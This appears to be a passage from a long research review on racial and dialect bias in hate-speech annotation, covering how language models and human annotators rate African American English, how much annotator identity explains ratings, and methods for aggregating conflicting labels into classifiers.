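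More recent models still rate the dialect more harshly. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared how 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China rated the same content in AAE and standard English. Eighteen rated the AAE versions as more toxic, with an average difference of 0.091 points across all 19. All 19 rated them as angrier, by 0.153 points on average, though this difference was statistically significant for only nine models.

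Because the content stays the same, this design doesn't need to assume that ordinary tweets in both dialects are equally toxic. It still depends on the two versions being equally polite, which can be hard to achieve when a phrase has no exact equivalent. On average, the models rated the AAE writers 0.688 points lower on how educated they seemed and 0.774 points lower on how professional their tone was. The gaps in toxicity and anger were much smaller.

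*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that adding dialect features to a text changed models' hate-speech verdicts more often than stating the speaker's identity did. The share of verdicts that changed varied with the speaker's ethnicity, and larger models were more consistent. Testing a model only by telling it that a speaker is Black could therefore miss much of its sensitivity to dialect.

### Posts that describe racism

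A post can also attract flags because it describes racism, even if its author writes in standard English. Lee, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied posts from a social network for neighbours. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal.

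Lee's (2023) doctoral thesis from the same line of research, *Won't you be my neighbor?*, compared accounts of racial discrimination with accounts of other bad experiences in the neighbourhood. Both algorithms and people censored the accounts of discrimination more, so general unpleasantness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the censorship.

An algorithm might flag a post about experiencing racism because it mentions race or quotes the insult. A neighbour might flag it because she considers the accusation unfair or thinks the subject will start a quarrel. The usual definitions of toxicity make it easier for people to flag these posts. Under Jigsaw's definition, for example, a rater could call an honest account toxic, even if it attacked nobody, because she found its accusation of racism "unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of the discussion.

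These mistakes also affect people other than the author. In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that seeing such posts suppressed gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and their place in it. If people stop describing racism as a result, their neighbours will also hear less about it. White Americans who know less about racism tend to perceive less of it, so hearing less about it could make it harder for them to recognise later posts as genuine complaints.

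The researchers then reworded the guidelines people use to decide what to flag. This reduced the suppression of posts about racism by people across the political spectrum. Unlike dialect priming, the new wording doesn't require anyone to guess a writer's race, because the post makes clear that the writer is describing their own experience. A platform that adopted it would still need to check that people continued to flag real abuse, since guidelines that discouraged all flagging would also protect these posts.

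## How much of the disagreement identity explains

Black and white annotators' ratings can differ on average even when an annotator's race barely helps to predict her rating. The average gap still matters when a team recruits annotators, because a different mix could change the labels. But when race predicts individual ratings this weakly, it is a poor substitute for asking an annotator her opinion.

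### Average gaps and individual ratings

In the 15-post study by Sap and colleagues, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85, and white participants gave them 3.59 (d = 0.30). If both groups' ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a random Black participant has a 58% chance of giving a higher rating than a random white participant, compared with 50% if the groups' averages were equal. The 58% comes from Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.21), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point.

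The share of the variation that race explains also depends on how many people belong to each group. If p is the proportion of Black participants, the formula is

r² = d² / [d² + 1/(p(1 − p))]

With 13% Black participants, the share of disagreement explained is 0.09/(0.09 + 8.84), or about 1%. The same gap would explain 2.2% if half the participants were Black, so the low figure is partly due to the mostly white sample.

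Racist beliefs correlated at −0.513 with the same offensiveness ratings, so they explain about 26% of the variation. Of two participants picked at random, the one with more racist beliefs would give the lower rating about 67% of the time. The table shows how much this helps predict one participant's average rating on the five-point scale.

| Known about the participant | Variation explained | Typical error |
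|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.87 points |
| Race | 1% | 0.86 points |
| Racist beliefs | 26% | 0.75 points |

These figures describe averages over five hand-picked posts, some of which resemble items on the racism scale. In the 571-post study, the coefficient linking annotators' racist beliefs to how offensive they rated anti-Black posts was only −0.131. If that coefficient is standardised, beliefs explained less than 2% of the variation in individual ratings.

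A characteristic that explains 1% of the variation can still affect labels, because averaging over a large sample tends to cancel out individual quirks but not a group difference. The average rating would be 3.62 if 13% of participants were Black and the rest white, and 3.72 if the two groups were the same size. That tenth of a point would change the verdict only on borderline posts, but the effect would be larger for a coded insult that most Black annotators recognise and most white annotators miss.

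### Annotators, texts and everything else

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) estimated how much of the variation in ten sets of ratings was explained by annotators' characteristics. Their regression gave each text its own baseline to separate differences between texts from differences between the people who rated them. The table shows the results for three datasets.

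| Dataset | Annotators' characteristics | The text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, larger study | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |

Across all ten datasets, the share explained by annotators' characteristics ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. For the first two datasets in the table, those characteristics included attitudes as well as demographics, so race alone must explain less than the figures shown.

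The same method explained 72% of the variation in how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier suggest that polarisation has made voting predictable, while judging a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation. The voters also all answered the same question, whereas annotators judge hundreds or thousands of different texts.

The "neither" column includes careless clicks, but also any annotator's steady habit of rating harshly. The regression had no term for each annotator's severity, so it left that habit unexplained.

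In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted models to eight international datasets of safety, toxicity and similar ratings, with a separate term for each rater and each item. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variation between raters by 5.25% on average. These demographic categories therefore left about 95% of the variation between severe and lenient raters unexplained.

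### Predicting a particular annotator

Assuming that a group's average describes each member is a form of the **ecological fallacy**. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 annotators, taken from the data Kumar's team collected.

The researchers' basic model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate output for each annotator, trained on that person's own ratings. A second version added a component for each demographic group, so that all women, for example, shared one. As a control, they randomly shuffled the group assignments. If the real groups carried useful information, the model using them should have performed better than the one using shuffled groups.

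Adding annotators' demographic groups to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of their toxicity ratings. The researchers scored predictions with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic ratings equal weight. For women's ratings, the basic model scored 62.2, the version with real groups 62.3 and the version with groups shuffled among annotators 62.4. For men's ratings, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar.

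The groups may still have rated differently. Each annotator supplied about 22 ratings, and the model trained on about three-quarters of them. Once it has learned from those that a particular woman rates severely, knowing her gender may not improve its predictions, even if women are more severe on average. The study also left out race and used comments on many subjects. Orlikowski and colleagues expected group information to help more when the texts concern the groups being modelled.

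In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment by 2,614 annotators. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

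The model predicted how annotators whose earlier ratings it was trained on would rate new texts. Adding their demographics improved the predictions a little, and adding their identification numbers improved them much more. The numbers are arbitrary, but they let the model use the same person's earlier ratings. Using demographics as well as identification numbers did not improve the predictions substantially further.

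Demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone when the model had no earlier ratings from the annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues explained the contrast by comparing annotators with common and unique profiles. In the offensiveness data, 17 people were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a non-binary Black person aged 18 to 24 with a high-school education. Demographics mainly helped with people like the second, whose profile was enough to identify them individually. The researchers also say that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their ratings more.

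The test with new annotators had limited power to detect racial differences in ratings. For offensiveness, the model learned from the ratings of 183 people and predicted those of 53 others. If the sample matched the US population, about two dozen of the 183 were Black. That is a small group from which to learn how Black and white annotators' ratings differ, especially if they differ only on certain comments.

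In a larger dataset, demographics do help somewhat in predicting how new annotators will rate comments. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, randomly split the Berkeley corpus into training and test sets 1,400 times, with no annotator in both sets. Demographics helped most when annotators had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. In one such case, adding demographics raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.660, while adding shuffled demographics lowered it to 0.645. In another case, where the text alone gave an AUC of 0.923, demographics added nothing. Identity seems to help most when the text alone predicts ratings less well, but the gain was small even then.

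Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) compared identity with individual habits in *Not Just Who or What*. They had 48 annotators each judge whether a word in each of 250 sentences was hateful, then checked what predicted disagreement with the majority. They measured the strength of each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. Disagreement was more strongly linked to the individual annotator (0.141) than to ethnicity (0.071) or gender (0.020). The strongest link (0.29) was with the combination of annotator and the aspect of a person that the word described, such as appearance or intelligence.

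Chance inflates Cramér's V when there are many categories, though. With about 12,000 ratings, 48 annotators and at least ten aspects, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.2. The combination of annotator and aspect was still statistically significant, so annotators probably react differently to different kinds of insult, but the V of 0.29 exaggerates how much.

### Language models asked to play an annotator

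Some researchers hoped to avoid recruiting varied annotators by describing a person to a language model and asking it to rate as that person would. Hu and Collier tried this with six models, including GPT-4, on samples from four datasets. On average, the descriptions improved results modestly, with the largest gains in models that had done badly without them. On tweets from Sap's larger study, Llama-2-70b's average error fell from 1.70 points to 0.91, while the error of GPT-4, the most accurate model, rose from 0.70 to 0.74.

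The models had some ability to use personal information. On survey questions where people's characteristics predicted their answers well, one model captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Those characteristics predict little in hate-speech data, so they gave the model much less useful information there.

Those models are now old, but later tests have not reversed the result. Cai and Zafarani gave demographic descriptions to three small models without training them for the task. Performance fell in five of six comparisons, and in the sixth it rose by less than two points. Saakyan and colleagues asked models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to predict whether most raters from countries with particular cultural values would consider a text unsafe. On D3CODE, the models did not consistently do better than always answering "unsafe" would.

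Neither team used the strongest current models, which might predict such ratings better. But how much any model can learn from an annotator's race is limited by how closely race is related to the ratings. Predicting one annotator's ratings well would require her earlier answers or relevant beliefs.

### Datasets with clearer demographic patterns

Other researchers do find that demographic groups rate differently. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset whose annotators match the US population in sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After adjusting for gender, age, education and differences between comments, Black annotators rated comments 0.288 points higher than white annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.309 points higher than the youngest group did,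 so age mattered at least as much as race.

These differences are consistent with Hu and Collier's estimate that all the demographics together explained 2.9% of the variation. A gap between groups can be statistically significant and still be small compared with the differences within each group.

The gaps are also less certain than the published p-values indicate, because the regression treated 50 ratings by one person almost like ratings by 50 people. If annotators' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 34 annotators were Black and 200 white, the standard error of the Black–white gap would be about 0.09 points. The Black–white gap of 0.288 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The white–Asian gap of 0.104 points could easily arise by chance, although the paper gives it a p-value of 0.006.

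Pei and Jurgens also compared the new ratings with the comments' original scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators' average ratings and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators'. They infer that the original annotators were probably white. But a typical comment had about six white raters and only about one Black rater, and an average of six ratings is much steadier than one rating. Given the low agreement in this dataset (alpha = 0.29), a correlation of 0.66 for an average of six ratings would fall to about 0.42 for a single rating, even if race made no difference. Most of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the number of raters.

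Race may also matter in combination with other characteristics. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed the DICES data, in which 252 people in the United States and India judged 1,340 conversations where someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Their model had separate terms for each rater and conversation, so it handled repeated ratings better than POPQUORN's regression did.

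Race alone made little clear difference, but race combined with gender did. East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than white men of rating a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. An analysis that considered race and gender only separately would have missed this, because the direction of the gap between men and women differed by race.

Some of these groups were tiny. The dataset had 24 Asian raters outside the South Asian category, so the result for East Asian women may depend on about a dozen people. The model also did not include the rater's country. If many South Asian raters lived in India, part of the apparent effect of ethnicity could be a difference between Indian and American raters.

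One conversation shows how much race might matter when a text draws on racial history. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, or in roughly seven of the 350 conversations the panel judged. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible here, but Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

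The characteristics in the main model explained 28% of the variation, but they included the phase of data collection, which was linked to the largest differences in ratings. A model with only rater and conversation terms explained 58.8%. Adding demographics and phase raised this to only 60.4%, mostly because they accounted for differences that the rater and conversation terms had already captured.

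### Why the results differ

The same annotators can look nearly identical or clearly divided depending on which texts they rate. Suppose a tenth of the comments in a dataset are about race, and Black annotators rate these half a standard deviation higher than white annotators do but rate everything else the same. If 13% of the annotators are Black, race would explain nearly 3% of the variation in ratings of the race-related comments but only about 0.03% across the whole dataset. A study of general toxicity could therefore correctly report that race is irrelevant, while a study of racist posts could correctly report a meaningful gap.

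Gaps in opposite directions, like those Larimore and colleagues reported for different topics, can also cancel out. Most of the regressions above would miss such gaps because they assume that a characteristic shifts ratings of every text by the same amount. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, instead measure whether the ratings of each comment form opposing camps and whether those camps match a demographic group. Using four sets of ratings, including Kumar's data and two from DICES, they concluded that gender and race consistently helped to explain the camps.

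That method needs more annotators per comment than most datasets have. Splitting five annotators by race leaves, at best, three in one group and two in the other, too few to show whether members of a group agree with each other. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that up to 20 annotators per comment are enough.

Merging racial groups can hide differences too. In POPQUORN, Hispanic annotators rated comments 0.301 points lower than white annotators, while Black annotators rated them 0.288 points higher. A "non-white" category with equal numbers of both would have almost exactly the same average as the white annotators. (The Hispanic figure has a large margin of error, which suggests that only a handful of people produced it.)

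Separating the groups helps only if each has enough raters. *DIVE*, a dataset of AI-generated images described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), has 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and age. In the analysis by Saakyan and colleagues, accounting for demographics reduced the variation between its raters by 8.9%, the largest statistically significant reduction among the eight datasets. This may be partly because a given gap between groups explains a larger share of the variation when the groups are equal in size.

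Crowd workers also choose their tasks. POPQUORN's annotators saw a warning about offensive content before they agreed to take part. If the people who find racist abuse most painful tend to decline, and they are disproportionately Black, the remaining Black annotators will seem less sensitive than Black Americans in general. Matching the sample to the census by race cannot fix this, because the people who declined may be replaced by others of the same race.

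### What a causal claim about race would require

Even a large and reliable gap between racial groups would not show that race caused it. The groups in a sample may also differ in age, education, region or first language, which can affect ratings. If a study happened to recruit older Black annotators and younger white ones, an age difference could be mistaken for a racial one. Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, trained classifiers on different groups' labels for personal attacks on Wikipedia. They found significant differences by age, education and first language, but not by gender, and had no data on race.

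Adjusting for every available characteristic can understate the role of race, because some of those characteristics are ways in which race affects people's lives. Suppose Black annotators rate racist posts 0.3 points higher than white annotators, but only 0.1 points higher than white annotators who have suffered as much abuse. The other two-thirds of the gap is still related to race, since many Black annotators suffered the abuse because they were Black. Researchers should adjust for age differences created by recruitment, but not for experiences of racism if they want to measure the whole difference associated with being Black in the United States.

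Researchers therefore need to say which cause they mean. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which found that demographic groups had different priorities when judging chatbot replies, explicitly makes no causal claim about identity. Researchers cannot randomly assign race, but they can randomly assign some of the things that may explain racial gaps, as psychologists have done with lessons about past racism. To show that knowledge explains the racial gap in ratings, a study would also need to find that Black and white annotators differ in what they know, and that the gap narrows when white annotators learn what Black annotators already knew.

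Experience of abuse is harder to study because researchers can't ethically expose people to it. A better design than Kumar and colleagues' survey would record people's experiences before they rate anything, then have them rate comparable posts several times over a few years. Researchers could then check whether people who became targets of racist abuse changed their ratings more than similar people who weren't targeted.

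## Turning conflicting ratings into labels and classifiers

When groups differ sharply over a post, the mix of annotators can decide its label, even if group membership explains little of the variation across the whole dataset. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B would call a post hateful, and group A makes up a fifth of the annotator pool. A team picks five people from the pool at random and takes a majority vote.

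### How a pool becomes a verdict

A random member of this pool has a 48% chance of saying "hateful" (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4). If p is that chance, the probability that at least three of the five say so is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The table compares the mixed pool with pools drawn from one group, and five raters with much larger panels.

| Pool | One rater says "hateful" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
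|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 80% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Only B | 40% | 32% | 2% | under 1% |
| 20% A, 80% B | 48% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that each rater is drawn separately and at random from a large pool, and that no rater's answer affects another's. Raters who discuss the post, or who all come from the same online forum, would break these assumptions.

Adding raters from the same pool doesn't restore A's view, because a larger panel measures the pool's opinion more precisely, and slightly under half of this pool considers the post hateful. Reserving exactly one of the five places for A leaves the chance of a "hateful" label at 46%, because a random panel already has one A rater on average. Large panels would side with A only if A made up more than a quarter of the pool.

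With five raters, the label is also close to a coin toss. Out of 100 similar posts, about 46 would be labelled hateful and 54 would not, so a classifier would train on near-identical posts with opposite labels.

Many hate-speech datasets settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of these datasets, counted 48 that use a simple majority rule, 27 that bring in extra annotators and eight that resolve disagreements in meetings. The rule for ties can matter as much as the mix of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets in five African languages that count a two-two split among four annotators as hate. Under that rule, a group of four from the mixed pool would label the post hateful 66% of the time.

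A single label is easier to justify when annotators apply a written rule. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement was low among people who gave their personal view (Fleiss' kappa of 0.20) and among those who received only a short definition (0.15), but high among those with detailed guidelines (0.78). Guidelines can therefore remove much of the conflict from the ratings, but only because the people who write them settle disputed questions before annotation begins.

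### Giving some ratings more weight

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by weighting people's answers. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this method to annotators.

If half of the target population belonged to A, each A rating in the example would get a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each B rating 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The weighted share of "hateful" ratings would then be 60%, which would change the label to "hateful". But if A makes up 20% of both the population and the pool, every weight is 1 and the result stays the same. Weighting corrects for an unrepresentative pool, but a minority can still be outvoted when the pool matches the population.

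Weighting also works poorly with five raters per post. About a third of the panels (0.8⁵) would include nobody from A, leaving no A rating to weight up. On a panel with one A rater, her vote would count as much as the other four together, so the label would depend heavily on who she was.

Eckman and colleagues tested weighting by simulating ratings of 3,000 tweets from a population in which half the people flag tweets readily and half are more reluctant. A balanced training set had six ratings per tweet from each type. A skewed set had six from reluctant annotators and three from the others, and an adjusted set counted each of those three twice.

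For offensive language, classifiers trained on skewed ratings estimated the share of people who would flag a tweet less accurately, and the error grew as the two types of annotators' ratings diverged. Training on the adjusted set corrected this. F1, which measures only yes-or-no labels, hardly differed between the training sets, so checking F1 alone would have missed the problem.

For hate speech, which was much rarer, weighting improved the results only on tweets that divided the annotators. The simulation may be partly responsible. Reluctant annotators can't flag a tweet less than 0% of the time, so making the other half stricter raises the average for tweets that few people flagged. The classifiers were apparently still scored against the original share of flags, which would penalise one trained on the balanced set.

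The simulation was also an easy case for weighting, because an annotator's type accounted for every systematic difference between annotators. Race explains much less of the variation in real ratings, so weighting by race alone would correct less. Many teams couldn't weight existing data this way, because 78 of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, more than half, report no annotator demographics.

### Keeping every rating

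If a dataset includes individual ratings, later users can replace the majority vote with another rule. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguished four levels of detail. A dataset can contain only the final label, the share of annotators who chose each label, each person's ratings under an anonymous number, or those ratings plus information about the person. Only the last would show that A and B disagreed about the example post.

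Prabhakaran and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how often individual annotators agreed with the majority label. When annotators rated texts as positive or negative, average agreement was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The published test implies about 2,390 data points, but the dataset had 1,481 annotators, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The result shows that majority labels can favour one group's view. The researchers did not compare racial groups on hate speech, so it doesn't show how large the effect is when people judge racism.

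They recommend releasing individual ratings, adding annotators' backgrounds where this can be done responsibly, and documenting how annotators were recruited. Detailed backgrounds can make people identifiable, though, and complete records don't make up for having too few raters. Röttger and colleagues say it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators to get a representative picture of opinion about one post. Five ratings from the example pool would typically include one from A, which is little evidence of what A thinks.

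### Predicting each annotator

A classifier can estimate how each annotator would have rated posts she never saw. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tried this in *Dealing with Disagreements* on the Gab hate-speech dataset, in which about three of the 18 annotators had labelled each post.

Their model, like the basic one in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, had a shared part and a separate output for each of the 18 annotators. To label a new post, it predicted all 18 votes and took the majority. Training took 22 minutes, compared with about 21 for an ordinary classifier and 158 for 18 separate models.

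The model's F1 against the majority labels was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained directly on those labels. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, but the model also caught fewer of the posts labeled hateful, 60% compared with the ordinary classifier's 69%. One post it missed was "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which everyone who rated it had called hateful.

The split between the predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty, so a platform could use it to send divisive posts to human moderators. The method did less well on a dataset about emotions, in which some of the 82 annotators had supplied fewer than 100 ratings, too few for the model to learn how they rate.

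Taking the majority of the predicted votes brings back the original problem. If a model perfectly predicted the votes of 100 people from the example pool, 48 of those votes would be "hateful" and the post's label would still be "harmless".

Since 2025, researchers have also used large language models to predict how individual annotators will label a text. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a model some of an annotator's earlier labels and asked it to label a new text as that person would. The model predicted individual labels effectively, and combining its predictions gave competitive estimates of how annotators would split. This was an entry in a public contest described by Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Another entrant first trained a model on more than 40 datasets with high disagreement, then gave it as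 many of the annotator's past answers as possible.

The contest covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference, so these results don't show how well the methods predict judgements of racism. The previous edition, in 2023, used hate-speech data. Both entries also relied on earlier labels from each person whose view they predicted, which a team won't have for a new annotator.

Belay and colleagues instead predicted the votes of groups of like-minded annotators. They calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on the posts both had rated, then used these agreement rates to sort the annotators into clusters, usually three. Each cluster voted on a label for each post. They trained a model to predict the clusters' labels, and the majority label across clusters became the final one. This method requires no demographic information.

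On 13 hate-speech datasets, 12 of them in African languages, the best version's average macro F1 was 73.9, compared with 61.2 for classifiers trained on majority labels. Clustering explains little of this gain. In seven of the datasets, every annotator rated every post or there were only three or four annotators, so each annotator was treated as a separate "cluster". In the other six, the average was 72.1 with clusters and 71.5 with a separate output for each annotator.

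Two very weak comparison scores also inflate the gain. The ordinary classifier scored 47.4 on the English data, almost exactly what it would get by always answering "not hateful", and 21.0 on the isiZulu data, close to the score for giving the same answer every time. Without these two datasets, the averages are 72.5 and 66.1.

A majority vote among clusters can still override a minority's ratings. If the program put all of A in one cluster and split B between the other two, A's rating of the example post would lose by two votes to one.

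### Predicting the target group's ratings

A model can also estimate how the people a post attacks would rate it. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system that first identified the group a post might harm. A second part predicted an annotator's rating from the post and details about the annotator, such as age, race, politics and experience of toxic comments. The system then combined the predicted ratings of annotators who belonged to the identified group.

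The researchers tested the system on the toxicity ratings that Kumar's team had collected. Its average error in predicting the target group's mean rating was 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model that had no information about the annotators. Because the test used ratings by members of the target group, it measured how well the system predicted their views rather than the majority's.

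Race alone did little to improve predictions. A model given only the annotator's race predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.88 points, the same as a model given no information about the annotator. The full description, including survey answers, reduced the error to 0.69. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions fitted more than one annotator, so the model may have partly learned to recognise individuals. Such detailed descriptions also create a privacy risk because they could help someone identify an annotator.

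The system was less reliable at identifying whom a post attacked. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right group or groups in 58% and was at least partly right in 81%. A third of the groups it missed were defined by race, more than by any other characteristic, though race may also have been the most common target.

If the system doesn't recognise that a coded insult is about Black people, it won't use Black annotators' predicted ratings, which can undo the benefit of the other stages. Fleisig and colleagues warn against using predictions instead of recruiting people from minority groups. They suggest using the predictions to find posts that need more ratings from a particular community.

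### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person running a classifier choose whose predicted ratings count. A moderator specifies characteristics such as race, gender and politics for 12 jurors. The system draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the description, predicts each juror's toxicity rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages.

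Much like a film recommender, the model predicts a rating by combining the comment's wording with what it has learned about the annotator and her demographic groups. On Kumar's data, its average error for individual ratings was 0.61 points, compared with 0.81 for a version that used the groups but not the individual annotator, and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier was particularly inaccurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.87 for white annotators. The model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60 respectively.

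Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had on average 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool, and they reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The researchers did not compare them with a jury that matched the original pool, so some of the reversals may have come from the different model rather than the choice of jurors.

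In the example, a jury with three A members and nine B members would split six to six on average. Replacing one B member with an A member would shift the average towards "hateful", so the choice of who fills that seat could decide the label.

This makes the choice visible but doesn't ensure that it is fair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator could exclude a relevant group or select racist jurors, and that a company could blame its jury for unpopular decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can challenge it. The system also can't represent people missing from the data. When moderators requested more people with a particular combination of identities than the dataset contained, the researchers had to drop those seats.

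### Tests that reward agreement with the majority

A classifier that reflects a minority's view can score worse on a test set labelled by majority vote. Suppose a minority of annotators agrees with the majority on 90 of 100 test posts, and the other ten are insults that usually only the minority recognises. A classifier that always follows the majority would score 100%, while one that always follows the minority would score 90%. If the minority's ratings were the answer key, the scores would be reversed. A developer who compares only the scores against majority labels would choose the classifier that misses all ten insults.

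Belay and colleagues scored their models against majority labels, as did Davani and colleagues in their main comparison. Their results therefore show that individual ratings can help predict majority labels, but not that the models represent minorities better. Davani and colleagues also compared predictions with each annotator's own labels, and their model reached an F1 of 63.2 on that test.

High scores against majority labels can also hide how many people disagree with a classifier. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test accounted for dissenting annotators. A classifier that gives each comment a single verdict cannot satisfy everyone when people disagree, so no improvement in the technology could eliminate the whole drop.

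The LeWiDi-2025 contest tested models in two ways instead of scoring them against majority labels. In one test, models predicted the share of annotators who would choose each label. If two out of five people call a post hateful, a model that predicts 45% scores much better than one that predicts 5%, although both would count as correct under a majority vote. In the other test, models predicted each annotator's label, and the organisers measured how often or by how much the predictions were wrong.

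Predicted shares are hard to test with few raters. Even if a model correctly predicted that 48% of the example pool would call the post hateful, its prediction would differ from the share in a random panel of five by 19 percentage points on average. The test also depends on the make-up of the pool, because 48% is correct only if a fifth of the annotators belong to group A.

Comparing a classifier's predictions with each annotator's own ratings avoids the vote, but the average error still mostly reflects the largest group. Reporting errors by group reveals differences that this average hides. In Kumar's data, where about three-quarters of the ratings came from white annotators, the ordinary classifier's error was 0.90 overall but 1.12 for Black annotators.

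Separate scores are useful only if each group has enough test posts. Suvarna and colleagues also reported accuracy for each of their eight target groups. On posts about Black people, OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not trained on their dataset, agreed with insiders 74.6% of the time. The model they trained on insiders' labels agreed 71.8% of the time. These percentages imply about 71 test posts, so the gap is two posts.

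## Who should label potentially harmful text

Before a team can train or test a classifier, it has to decide whose labels count as correct. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of answers from "democratic" to "expert-driven". They argue that every member's view matters when a community sets its own norms, but that it would be unreasonable to let people without medical training label medical text. A team that takes a majority vote of whoever signed up has also chosen a point on this range, often without realizing it.

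Calling annotators "biased" can hide the choice of who should label, because the word has two meanings, which Fleisig and colleagues separate. In statistics, an annotator is biased if her ratings are far from the correct value, which teams usually take to be the average. In ordinary speech, a biased person is prejudiced. Suppose four people rate a post 1 for hatefulness and a fifth, who recognises a coded insult, rates it 5. The average is 1.8, so she looks the most biased in the statistical sense, although the other four missed the insult.

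### The people a text targets

Classifiers learn what counts as racist from annotators, and Larimore and colleagues argue that this standard should reflect the views of the people it affects most. Labels for anti-Black racism should therefore ideally reflect how Black people interpret a post, and the team suggests that Black annotators' ratings might carry extra weight in training.

One difficulty is that Black readers disagree among themselves, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs. A defender of the argument can reply that this disagreement is no reason to ask white readers instead, since a dataset could record that 60% of Black annotators objected to a post. That record is enough for a study of opinion, but a platform has to remove the post or keep it, and the annotators' race doesn't determine whether 40% or 60% objecting is enough to remove it.

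### Knowledge, harm and a right to be heard

People who prefer that the targets of hate speech label it may think that targets know more about it, that they bear the harm, or that they are owed a say. These reasons often go together, but each justifies recruiting different people.

If a team would choose annotators by race because of what they know about racism, it should select for that knowledge directly. Many Black Americans have it, but not all do, and some white people have it too. Larimore and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Jessie Daniels of "cloaked" websites, which are run by white supremacists but appear to promote racial justice. Understanding racism helped people identify these sites more than internet skills did. A team persuaded by this evidence could test candidates on coded phrases and hire those who recognise them, whatever their race.

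*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, also treats lived experience as expertise. It cites research in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers. But the people with experience were volunteers, so motivation may explain some of their advantage. Knowledge also matters less when everybody understands the post. Two annotators who know what a slur means can still disagree about whether a joke that uses it is acceptable.

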